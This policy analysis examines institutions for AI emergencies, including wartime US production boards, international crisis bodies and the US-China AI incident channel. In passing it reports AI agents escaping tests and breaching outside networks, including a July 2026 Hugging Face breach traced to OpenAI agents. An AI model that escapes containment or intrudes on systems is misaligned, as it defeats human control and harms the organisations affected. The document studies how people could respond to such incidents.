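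Politicisation is the harder objection to answer. The commerce secretary can dismiss CAISI's leader at will, and CAISI's remit has changed with the administration. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms. But a fixed term protects an official only if the courts stop the president from ending it early, and Trump dismissed two members of the FTC in 2025 despite a law meant to protect them. The deadlines and the requirement for written reasons may protect the agency better. A president could still press it to issue an order, but someone would have to justify the order in writing within a month, and a judge could read the justification.

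On balance, the ladder improves considerably on the June order, even if it cannot keep politics out. It covers some AI emergencies less fully, because its remedies mainly concern how people use a released model. Congress would have to specify whether a temporary order could also stop an internal test or a training run.

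## What did the American war boards show about persuasion and command?

The priority and allocation powers in the Defense Production Act descend from those of the boards that coordinated American industry in the two world wars. In both wars the government started with a body that could only advise, found it too weak, and gave its successors more power. Officials who held that power still did a lot of bargaining.

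### The War Industries Board, 1917–18

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 without stockpiles of equipment or plans to create them, according to a U.S. Army history. The Council of National Defense, a committee of six cabinet secretaries, had the job of coordinating industry but could not compel anyone to take its advice. Five purchasing agencies inside the War Department often competed for the same materials and factories.

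President Woodrow Wilson created the War Industries Board within the council on 28 July 1917, largely through executive orders and improvised arrangements. Secretary of War Newton Baker had opposed the idea, and his hostility limited what the board could do, as 1914-1918-online's *War Industries Board* (2014) explains. The first chairman broke down under the strain. The second resigned because he believed the board lacked authority, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

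That winter, shortages of transport, labour and materials seriously slowed the war programme, and many politicians wanted a munitions ministry like Britain's. Wilson acted to prevent one, according to the encyclopaedia entry *War Industries Board (WIB)*. On 4 March 1918 he appointed Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier, as chairman of the board, gave it the final say on which deliveries came first, and made it independent of the council.

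Priorities were the board's main tool. It ranked orders by their importance to the war, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-ranked ones first. A company that refused to cooperate could lose access to the materials it needed for its other products. The board could hurt a car maker by sending its steel elsewhere, without going to court.

Yet Baruch had to negotiate with large industries such as steel and motor vehicles. The war effort needed what they made, so closing their factories as punishment would probably have hurt the army too. A Macmillan textbook says that he won compliance mainly through lucrative contracts.

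During the bargaining, companies faced the possibility that the government would take what it could not buy. EBSCO credits Baruch with authority to requisition supplies and commandeer plants, but Congress had given these powers to the president, and Baruch had them only because Wilson delegated them. A company that defied Baruch therefore had to consider how Wilson might respond.

Baruch did not control the whole war economy, since the armed forces kept setting their own procurement priorities and separate administrations ran food, fuel and the railways. A legend later grew up that he had been an economic dictator, and Time's *U.S. At War* (1943) claimed that in many ways he had wielded more power than Wilson. Cuff's *Bernard Baruch* (1969) challenged the legend and noted that textbooks of the time still repeated it. Baruch had little reason to correct a story that had made him the country's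 best-known expert on mobilisation. In 1941 he was urging the government to put priorities and production under one agency.

The board closed in December 1918, a month after the armistice, and played no part in returning industry to peacetime work. Baruch had led it for only about eight months of the war. The board's influence lasted longer, partly through people who had worked with it. Hugh Johnson, the army's representative on the board, went on in 1933 to run the National Recovery Administration, which tried to bring government and business together against the Depression.

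### Five bodies in about three years

Between the world wars, the War Department wrote plans for a single powerful agency that would take charge of industry when the next war began. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, explains that the plans made no provision for large-scale mobilisation in peacetime. Officers noticed this and sought a law allowing the plan to be activated in a declared national emergency, but Congress never passed it. President Franklin Roosevelt rejected the final version of the plan in 1939 because he was unwilling to give one agency so much control or to take the political blame for imposing controls in peacetime. He then built a war organisation piece by piece.

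| Body | Created | Power added | Main failure | What became of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Advisory Commission (NDAC) | May 1940 | Reviewing defence contracts and, from October, setting priorities | No single head; industry converted only if it wanted to | Divided among OPM and several other agencies |
| Office of Production Management (OPM) | January 1941 | Central planning of defence production, with power to put military orders first | No say over what the military asked for; rivalry with the office for prices and civilian goods | Continued under SPAB, then passed to the WPB |
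| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board (SPAB) | August 1941 | Dividing materials among military, allied and civilian uses | Too little authority and capacity to mobilise the whole economy | Passed to the WPB |
| War Production Board (WPB) | January 1942 | All the president's powers over industry and materials | Repeated disputes with the armed services | Passed to the Civilian Production Administration in 1945 |
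| Office of War Mobilization | 1943 | Settling disputes between agencies for the president | None comparable; its remit grew to include the return to peacetime production | Passed to the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion in October 1944 |

Roosevelt set up the NDAC without a new law, because Congress had never repealed the statute behind the old Council of National Defense. The commission's members were mostly business executives paid a dollar a year. Although it relied on cooperation, it launched a $9 billion expansion of defence production involving 531 manufacturers. But the armed services controlled the buying, and the commission could not get reliable figures from them on what they needed.

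Critics wanted one person in charge. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, a chapter of the government's 1946 history of its war administration, explains why Roosevelt resisted. Almost anyone he chose would have seemed to represent business or labour, and he needed support from both.

Roosevelt therefore gave OPM two leaders, William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader. When reporters asked why he did not want one responsible head, he said he had one and "his name is Knudsen and Hillman". According to the official history, which is generally sympathetic to Roosevelt, the partnership worked much better than critics expected.

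OPM had more trouble with the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, created in April 1941. The price office decided how to divide the materials left over after defence needs, but only OPM could order companies to follow those decisions. OPM's staff disliked carrying out another agency's programmes, and the price office accused OPM of converting industry too slowly.

The price office also tried to restrain prices without power to control them. People joked that its edicts were constitutional because they were protected as free speech. The official history describes this "jaw-bone" price control as better than inaction but somewhat disappointing.

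SPAB put the heads of the rival agencies on one board, and OPM carried out its decisions. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, another chapter of the official history, acknowledges that the arrangement was untidy. The board's executive director, Donald Nelson, was Knudsen's subordinate in one role and perhaps his superior in another. Defence production was 26% higher in October 1941 than in August, when Roosevelt created SPAB, but the chapter warns against assuming that the board caused the increase.

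After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, Roosevelt merged OPM and SPAB into the WPB and gave all its powers to Nelson as chairman. The rest of the board only advised him. Most of the staff and activities carried over, so production did not have to wait for a new organisation.

### Cars before and after Pearl Harbor

The car industry gives the clearest comparison of persuasion and command, because officials tried both on the same companies within a year. In 1940 car makers sold about 3.7 million cars and used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. Only 8% of their workers had moved to defence work. Sales were recovering from the Depression, and companies saw little reason to spend money on tools and factories they might not need after the war.

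The union leader Walter Reuther proposed in 1940 that the big car makers convert to aircraft production. Company executives and many federal officials rejected the plan at first, according to the historian Christopher Tassava.

On 17 April 1941 Knudsen gathered the manufacturers and proposed cutting car production by 20% for six months, starting in August, and they largely agreed. After further talks, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted a cut of 21.5%, medium-sized companies accepted 15%, and small ones were exempt. But the cuts were measured against a year of record output, so the companies gave up fewer sales than it seems. AI developers could likewise make a slowdown look larger than it is by measuring it against their busiest year of training.

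The price office thought the agreement too weak and announced a compulsory cut of 50% without consulting OPM. After a long argument between the two agencies, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43% for the year from August 1941. (One of the histories that Wanek consulted gives 50%.)

In January 1942 the WPB went much further, and at its first meeting ordered the car industry to stop making passenger cars once it had filled that month's quotas. The industry's defence work grew by 46% in the next two months, and by July an estimated 95% of the industry was working on defence.

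Wanek attributes the slow start largely to a lack of authority. The sequence of events partly supports him, because the compulsory cut was about twice as deep as the negotiated one and came while the country was still at peace. But officials had been slow to use the power they already had. In October 1940 Roosevelt delegated his priority power to the NDAC, which could have imposed distribution controls on private companies but never did. In May 1941 Congress gave the president a clear power to allocate scarce materials among civilian uses, but he took three months to decide which officials would exercise it.

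Politics explains much of this hesitation. On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives voted by only 203 to 202 to keep drafted soldiers in service beyond their first year. Many members did not think the country was in danger. According to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, Roosevelt had to postpone decisions about industry until Congress had settled the question of the army. The chapter argues that a government that builds a full war organisation in peacetime, while the nation is unsure of its purpose, will badly strain the coalition that supports it.

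The shared emergency therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as legal power. Legal power roughly doubled the cut before Pearl Harbor, but the complete stop came only after the attack. The attack also brought Roosevelt broader war powers, so the comparison cannot neatly separate the effect of the emergency from that of legal power.

The companies also needed other work. OPM had avoided deeper cuts partly because it feared workers would lose their jobs before defence contracts were ready, and it did not know how much equipment the military would need. Even willing companies lacked suitable tools, and the designs of military equipment kept changing. By 1942 the government could offer the car makers enormous orders, which made the halt in car production much easier to bear.

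For AI, this suggests that officials with the legal power to order a pause may not use it while the danger is still in dispute. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring them to act on a defined finding, but somebody would still have to make that finding before everyone agreed there was an emergency.

### Why the strongest board still had to fight

A priority rating moves an order ahead of others, but it does not create more material. Suppose a mill can produce 100 tonnes of steel in a month and receives top-rated military orders for 150. It has to put civilian customers last, but it cannot use the ratings to choose which military orders to leave unfilled, because they all have the same rating. If it gives each military customer two-thirds of its order, a tank factory might be unable to finish any tanks.

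By the second half of 1942 such conflicts were disrupting the war effort. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed briefly when materials stopped arriving.

The WPB's first remedy, the Production Requirements Plan, had manufacturers submit their needs directly to the board every quarter. This proved too cumbersome, so the Controlled Materials Plan replaced it and was in full operation by 1 July 1943. Under the new plan, the WPB divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium into quarterly allotments for 14 claimant agencies, including the War and Navy Departments (U.S. Naval Institute, *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts*, 1943). The armed services then distributed their shares to their contractors. An agency that wanted more tanks had to fit them into its allotment, so it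 gained less by calling everything urgent.

The WPB could have avoided some of these disputes by taking over military buying, as Roosevelt's order allowed, but Nelson refused. He told a Senate committee led by Harry Truman that he had been almost overzealous in leaving contracts with the army and navy. He thought the people he would have to recruit to award contracts, many of them from industry, would be exposed to great criticism. *Defensive War*, another part of the official history, reports that he also feared slowing production that had already reached $2.2 billion a month.

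These were good reasons in January 1942, but the decision weakened his board. Officials who placed contracts also needed to issue priority ratings, so the WPB delegated much of that power to the services as well. The military could then decide both what to order and how urgent it was. Its spending requests for 1943 totaled $110 billion, far more than industry could produce. The board and the services cut them to about $80 billion after several rounds of revision.

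Military officers also worked throughout the WPB's offices, where they could influence or delay its decisions. Roosevelt and Congress never agreed to proposals to put the board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military commanders. After a bitter struggle, Roosevelt confirmed the WPB's right to control production schedules, but the services soon regained influence through one of the board's committees.

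Senator Truman knew that Nelson had much more authority than he used, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Office of War Mobilization (and Reconversion)* (1996). In early 1943 Truman called for a War Mobilization Board and said he would create one by law if Roosevelt did not act. Roosevelt established the Office of War Mobilization that year, with James Byrnes as director.

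Giving Nelson more power might not have ended the quarrels, because his own board, the WPB, was a party to them. The board, the armed services and the agencies for manpower and oil could all claim to act for the president. Before Byrnes's appointment, somebody had to take each major dispute to Roosevelt or negotiate a compromise. When the official in charge of oil asked for wider powers in August 1942, the Bureau of the Budget spent four months reconciling the agencies' views.

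Byrnes had the president's authority to settle disputes between the agencies. His office also did not supply factories or buy weapons, so the agencies had less reason to see it as a rival.

In 1944, Byrnes mediated a dispute over Nelson's plan to let some manufacturers prepare for civilian production. The services thought this premature while soldiers were still fighting, and Paul McNutt, head of the War Manpower Commission, feared that it would keep workers away from places that needed them. Byrnes got Nelson and McNutt to agree to introduce the changes in stages that summer. This gave each side part of what it wanted, but renewed fighting in Europe led the WPB to suspend the plans that winter.

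The Super Intelligence Force has a similar advantage, since it answers to President Trump and his chief of staff. It could help settle an argument between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department over whether to restrict a model. But Byrnes settled disputes between agencies that already controlled materials and contracts. In an AI emergency, an office like his could decide that developers should pause, but another agency would need the legal power to make them.

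### Could chips and electricity do the work of steel?

The war boards mainly tried to raise output, while an AI body might need to limit it. The closest wartime precedent for a pause is therefore the order to stop producing cars. It applied to the whole industry, so General Motors did not have to worry about losing customers to Ford. A compulsory pause could give American AI developers the same assurance about one another.

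But the car makers had no comparable foreign rival that could take the American market during the stoppage, whereas American AI developers would still have to worry about Chinese ones.

The car makers also got military contracts in return for the business they lost. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* estimates that by 1944 more than half of the labour force in manufacturing, mining and construction was working on military contracts. Washington could pay AI developers to test models or repair security flaws during a pause, which would keep staff employed and cover some costs. It would be harder to compensate a company that thought it was months from a decisive lead.

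Controlling computing chips looks like the nearest equivalent to controlling steel, since every frontier developer needs them. But a developer keeps its chips for years, whereas a car maker used up its steel as it built cars. Cutting off chip deliveries could delay a larger model planned for next year, but would not affect a training run already under way. It might help with AI research that speeds up over many months, but not with a breach like the one in July.

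Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same chips, so any allotment would become too large over time. Scher and colleagues raise this problem about limits on training. The WPB did not have to plan for a tank needing far less steel the following year.

Electricity is more like steel in that a data centre uses it continuously and stops without it. But a power company cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering a hospital's questions. Cutting the power would stop both, though a data centre with its own generators might carry on.

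The data centre's operator could be more selective, since it can close one customer's account and leave the others running. That would work best for developers that rent computing power. Google, which operates its own data centres, would have to cut itself off, so officials would need a direct order and inspectors to check that it had obeyed.

Wartime officials could count tonnes of steel and aluminium, but AI officials would also have to know how people were using the chips. A cap on the total number of chips would be simpler to enforce than limits on their use, but it would also restrict useful work.

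Time is another difference. Hacker (2025) points out in *Arsenal of Democracy* that the United States had years to mobilise before its heaviest fighting. Planners had expected mobilisation to take 18 months, and even that was too short. An AI body might have only days, so it could not go through four weaker versions first. It would need its legal powers, contacts and records of who has the chips before the emergency began.

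Hacker also warns that politics continued after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In an AI emergency, the armed services might again be among the hardest parties to restrain, because they could want a more capable model just when a civilian body wanted developers to stop. If that body left military contracts alone, as Nelson did, a developer might be able to continue the same research for the Pentagon.

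## What have international emergency bodies managed to do?

President Roosevelt could settle disputes between the War Production Board and the army. An international body usually has nobody above its members who can do that, so it depends on each state to carry out what they have all agreed. Four temporary bodies, none of which could command a state, show how much such a body can achieve.

| | Allied Maritime Transport Council, 1917–19 | International Y2K Cooperation Center, 1999–2000 | UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), 2014–15 | Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A), from 2020 |
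|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Make the best use of scarce Allied shipping | Help countries prepare for the date change | Coordinate the UN response to Ebola in West Africa | Develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines |
| Resources | Officials on their own governments' payrolls and a small secretariat in London | A small staff in Washington, with World Bank funding | UN staff, aircraft and vehicles, with headquarters in Ghana | About $24 billion, raised through partner agencies |
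| What it controlled | Joint plans; governments kept their ships | Meetings, advice and a reporting website | UN logistics, but no health ministry or foreign army | The partners' own purchases |
| Result | Joint import plans for the main commodities | Few serious failures anywhere | Two of three countries met its 60-day targets | Nearly 2 billion vaccine doses delivered by the end of 2023 |
| Main failure | Lost American support once the war was won | Could not check what countries reported | Built a new organisation in the middle of an epidemic | Rich countries bought their vaccines first |
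| End | Supreme Economic Council took over its remaining work | Closed on schedule in March 2000 | Handed its work to the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2015 | Wound down from late 2022; its vaccine arm closed at the end of 2023 |

### The Allied shipping council

In 1917 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Allied shipyards could replace them, and Britain, France, Italy and the United States were competing for the ships that remained. Late that year the four countries agreed to create the Allied Maritime Transport Council. Its ministers met only occasionally, and an executive of officials from the four countries, including Arthur Salter of Britain and Jean Monnet of France, did the daily work.

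Committees of national experts drew up an import programme for each main commodity, such as wheat. The executive compared the programmes with the ships available, and its members argued about what to cut. Each member also worked on shipping for his own government and knew what his ministry would accept, so he could object before a plan was final. Afterwards he got his ministry to carry out its part.

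The Allies' supply of coal to Italy during the First World War shows what this coordination could achieve. Italy depended on imported coal, and the voyage from Britain through the Mediterranean was long and dangerous. In early 1918 the Allies arranged for France to send Italy coal by rail from southern French mines, while Britain replaced that coal by shipping its own to France, a much shorter route. No country could have arranged this exchange alone, and the shorter voyages freed ships for other uses.

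Salter argued in his 1921 book, *Allied Shipping Control*, that the method worked because it connected the departments that did the work, without sending every question through foreign ministries. He was describing his own achievement, so his account deserves some caution. Convoys and new American ships also eased the shortage in 1918. The persuasion also relied partly on Britain's leverage, because Britain had by far the largest fleet and its allies could not easily do without its ships.

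The council lost its influence as soon as the danger passed. In November 1918 Herbert Hoover, who ran the US Food Administration, said the US government would not accept even the appearance of Allied control over American resources after the war. The Supreme Economic Council, a new body at the peace conference, took over the remaining shipping work in early 1919.

### Could AI institutes or developers work this way?

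The obvious candidates are the AI safety and security institutes that several governments have set up. The institutes have agreements with developers, and their staff already test models together. But most of them lack the authority at home that Salter's colleagues had. By 1918 the British government controlled nearly all of the country's ocean-going merchant ships, so a British official who agreed to move some of them could usually get it done. An official from CAISI, the American institute, could agree with foreign colleagues that a model was dangerous but might still have to persuade the Commerce Department to act.

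The developers have the authority that the institutes lack. Each could send the executive who allocates its computing power, who would know which training runs could stop and what the company would lose by stopping them. A daily meeting of these executives might work very well for tracing an escaped agent, but it would be much harder to use for a pause. The Allies were all trying to win the same war, whereas the executives would be learning their competitors' plans. Under American law, they would want the protection of a section 708 agreement before discussing a joint pause.

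The most promising version would probably include a technical executive from each developer and an official from each government with the legal power to act. It would also need to exist before an emergency. Salter and his colleagues already knew each other when the council was created, because they had spent years working on wartime shipping problems.

### Y2K, Ebola and Covid-19

The International Y2K Cooperation Center had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly when its emergency would arrive, because many computer programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. The centre opened under UN auspices in February 1999, after national coordinators from more than 120 countries had met. It encouraged neighbouring countries to plan together, passed on technical advice, and ran a website where coordinators reported their status as midnight moved around the world.

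Almost nothing went badly wrong, but it is hard to say how much credit the centre deserves, because some countries that prepared late, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Governments had good reasons to cooperate, since fixing a power grid's software did not help a rival and nobody lost an advantage by telling others how to do it. The same is sometimes true of sharing warnings about AI incidents, but not of a joint slowdown.

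UNMEER, the UN's first emergency health mission, began on 19 September 2014, about six weeks after WHO had declared Ebola an international emergency. It aimed for responders to isolate and treat 70% of patients and bury 70% of the dead safely within 60 days. By the deadline of 1 December, Guinea and Liberia had met both targets and Sierra Leone had fallen short.

It is unclear how much the mission contributed to these results. New cases in Liberia had begun to fall before many of the foreign-built treatment centres opened, partly because communities had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. UNMEER also had to recruit staff, find offices and work out its relations with agencies already there while people were dying. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 recommended against creating similar UN missions in future health emergencies. The mission closed on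 31 July 2015, when the epidemic was much smaller but not yet over.

ACT-A took the opposite approach and relied on existing organisations. WHO and its partners launched it in April 2020, weeks after WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic. It had no legal identity of its own. Agencies such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, divided the work among themselves and kept their own boards and budgets.

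This got the work started quickly and with real funding. But the vaccine arm, COVAX, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that. COVAX could pay for vaccines, but it could not stop rich countries from getting them first through their own contracts with manufacturers. In March 2021 India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, also restricted exports to deal with its own outbreak. Gavi still credits COVAX with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries.

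An AI body would face the same limit if it asked a leading developer or its government to give up its lead, because the parties most able to act alone would still be free to do so.

### The UN's emergency platform

To avoid improvising the next response, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. A policy brief in March 2023 filled in the details. The platform would be a set of protocols rather than a permanent body. When a global shock hit several regions and sectors at once, the protocols would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others. The brief's examples of such shocks included a pandemic and a major disruption in cyberspace.

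The controversial part was that Guterres wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to convene the platform automatically, after consulting governments, so that he would not have to wait for them to negotiate a mandate during the crisis. Each platform would run for a limited period, which he could extend if necessary.

Many states objected because they feared that a UN official could declare an emergency affecting their territory without their consent, or that a platform would intrude on the roles of the Security Council and existing agencies. Supporters could reply that the platform could not give orders and that states would still make their own decisions. But declaring an emergency is itself a form of power, since it directs attention and money and pressures governments to act.

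The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, kept the aim but dropped the automatic authority. It asks the Secretary-General to consider how to strengthen the response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. He can still call people together. But states were unwilling to give up in advance even the decision to hold a meeting, which is discouraging for proposals such as MAGIC, whose members would hand over the power to stop AI development.

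### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from the same deadlock. In their Chatham House paper, they argue that governments unwilling to accept binding rules on AI now can at least draft them for later use, because leaders in a crisis have too little time to negotiate from scratch. Their model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American-led negotiators had drafted limits on certain refrigerant gases years before governments were ready to accept them, and the draft made a quick agreement possible in Kigali in 2016.

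A draft AI agreement would need its main obligations, scope and terms settled in advance. It should be modular, so that governments could use the part about stolen models without accepting the part about biological weapons, and it should rely on existing enforcement arrangements wherever possible. Diplomats could do most of this work without seeking ratification, because questions such as who pays and who gives up sovereignty could wait until the draft was ready to enter into force.

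That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest questions until the worst time to answer them. The Kigali negotiators also had an easier subject, because companies could sell other refrigerants, whereas an AI developer has no harmless substitute for the world's most capable model. Chatham House concedes that governments might not use the drafts even in a crisis.

Protocols inside existing institutions avoid part of this problem, because an institution can activate them without a new agreement between states. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and a UN office for digital technology could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. Both would begin their response when an agreed red line was crossed.

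Chatham House would also give AI institutes a formal role in emergencies. It proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from several countries, and thinks the international network of AI institutes would most likely host them. These teams would diagnose a threat and help governments respond together. The paper recommends starting with allies that already share intelligence, such as the G7 or Five Eyes countries.

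Governments would prepare domestic powers, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting a system, that would take effect under defined conditions and be subject to court review. These powers would give an institute's officials something closer to the authority that made the shipping executive effective. Without them, a rapid-response team might reach the right diagnosis in a day but find nobody with the authority to act on it.

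Another proposal would copy the humanitarian cluster system, which aid agencies adopted in 2005 after coordinating poorly in several disasters, including the Indian Ocean tsunami. Each cluster covers one kind of need, such as health, shelter or telecommunications, and has a lead agency known in advance. The lead agency brings the other organisations together, finds gaps in the response and is supposed to fill them itself if nobody else can. For AI, the institutes might lead on testing a suspect model, national cybersecurity agencies on containing an intrusion, and WHO on a biological threat.

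Like the preparedness office, clusters would have given Hugging Face someone to call in July 2026. They might also suit an emergency whose cause is unclear, since a hospital with failing computers needs help whether the cause is an AI agent or a bad software update. However, a cluster lead coordinates the organisations that came to help and has no power over the party causing the damage, which in this case might be a developer that does not yet realise it is responsible. UNMEER gives another reason for doubt, because the UN already had the cluster system in 2014 and still chose to build a separate mission.

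### The US-China incident channel

The most important arrangement between rivals, a government dialogue on AI between the US and China, is much more modest than any of these bodies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke then of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first talks, held in September during trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them "candid, in-depth and constructive".

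At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and to continue the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
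| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Bilateral, for SI incidents | Bilateral, for AI incidents |

The names differ mostly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". He claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. A more serious gap is that neither description defines an incident.

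Experts have suggested different definitions of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes that a notice be sent when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. A Hugging Face-style breach of a Chinese platform would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks and quickly refer anything involving nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

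*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian carried on Wallstreetcn, says that Chinese and US negotiators had little time in September and left the specifics for November. It says the two countries should first agree on grades of risk, then on which incidents they must report, how soon, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to comply. It also calls for more countries to join the wider discussion of AI governance.

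Bessent gave the clearest account of American aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The channel was not yet working. A few days before the leaders met again, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described them as still trying to move the idea forward, and an investor asked who would sit at each end of the channel.

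Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a vaguer account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

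The military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden reached a similar understanding in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed.

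The dialogue is separate from the leaders' meetings. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed its next round for 27 November and were preparing for it through the same channels as their trade talks. Using those channels gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials, but it could also make AI safety a bargaining chip in tariff disputes.

### Why rivals find this harder than allies

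The shipping council's members wanted one another to succeed, since a convoy that reached France also helped Britain. Each country could also check the others' honesty fairly well by counting the ships that came into port. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, each fear the other's success. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

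Rivalry complicates even a simple warning. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that this was an accident. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, since a country that had launched an attack would say the same thing. Technical records could make the claim more convincing, but they might also reveal what the model can do or how to exploit the weakness it found. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

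A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Triolo thinks the channel cannot do much until both countries require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force was still working on its reporting system in November. A hotline to Beijing would have carried no warning during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

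Either side can also decline to answer a hotline. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. A frightened or angry government may not want to talk. Regular exchanges between the technical staff on each side would make a refusal less likely, because the staff would already know each other and have handled smaller incidents together.

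The channel nevertheless requires much less trust than a joint pause. A warning can be useful even to a recipient that doubts it, because the recipient can search its own networks. A promise to stop training is of very little use unless someone can check it. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. Inspectors might avoid part of the Chinese objection by counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use instead of examining the models, but they would still need permission to enter.

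Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze, and the United States does not want to give up its lead. A realistic next step would be for the two governments to agree on what counts as an incident and keep a few named people on duty in each capital. This would not slow either country's research, but it could prevent an escaped AI agent from causing a confrontation that neither government wanted.

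## How long do temporary bodies last?

The Y2K centre closed after 13 months and the UN's Ebola mission after ten, but a handful of cases cannot show how long such bodies usually last. Political scientists have tracked the survival of hundreds of American agencies and international organisations. Most of these had no planned end date, so the studies are a better guide to emergency bodies that become established than to those that close within months.

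### Measuring survival

To measure how long a body lasted, a researcher needs its start and end dates, and both can be unclear. For example, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force 11 days before its 120-day window opened. A body might end when its legal authority lapses, when its last employee leaves, or when another organisation takes over its work.

Many bodies are still open when a study ends. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the researcher knows only that the body lasted at least that long. Leaving them out makes organisations look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a government creates ten bodies, and 20 years later six have closed. A researcher who counted only those six might find an average lifespan of four years, even though the other four bodies have lasted at least 20.

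Researchers avoid this problem by estimating the termination risk, the chance that an existing body closes within the next year. The simplest estimate divides the number of closures by the total number of years that all the bodies, including the survivors, were open. In this example, that is 6 divided by 104, or about 5.8% a year.

If the risk of closing is a constant 10% a year, 90% of bodies remain open after one year, 81% after two, and about 59% (0.9⁵) after five. But the risk may change as a body ages. The table shows the percentage of bodies still open under three invented patterns of risk.

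| End of year | Constant risk: 10% every year | Falling risk: 20, 12, 8, 6, then 4% | Risk that peaks in year three: 2, 8, 20, 15, then 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 98 |
| 2 | 81 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 | 65 | 72 |
| 4 | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| 5 | 59 | 58 | 58 |

All three patterns leave almost the same share of bodies open after five years. But 20% of bodies close in their first year if the risk of closure falls with age, compared with only 2% if it peaks in year three. The five-year figure is therefore nearly useless for a body that has to work through a crisis of a few months.

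### How often American agencies close

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) examined the common belief that government agencies hardly ever die by comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. He concluded that agencies were generally durable but not immortal. According to Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, only 27 of the 421 agencies in Kaufman's sample had closed. That is about 6%, but it understates the closure rate because most of the 421 were newer agencies, included because they were open in 1973. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15% had closed by 1973, or roughly a third of 1% a year.

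Lewis objected that Kaufman's method favours durable agencies. Kaufman would have missed an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960, because it existed in neither 1923 nor 1973. He would also have missed the War Production Board and the other bodies that President Roosevelt set up between 1940 and 1943.

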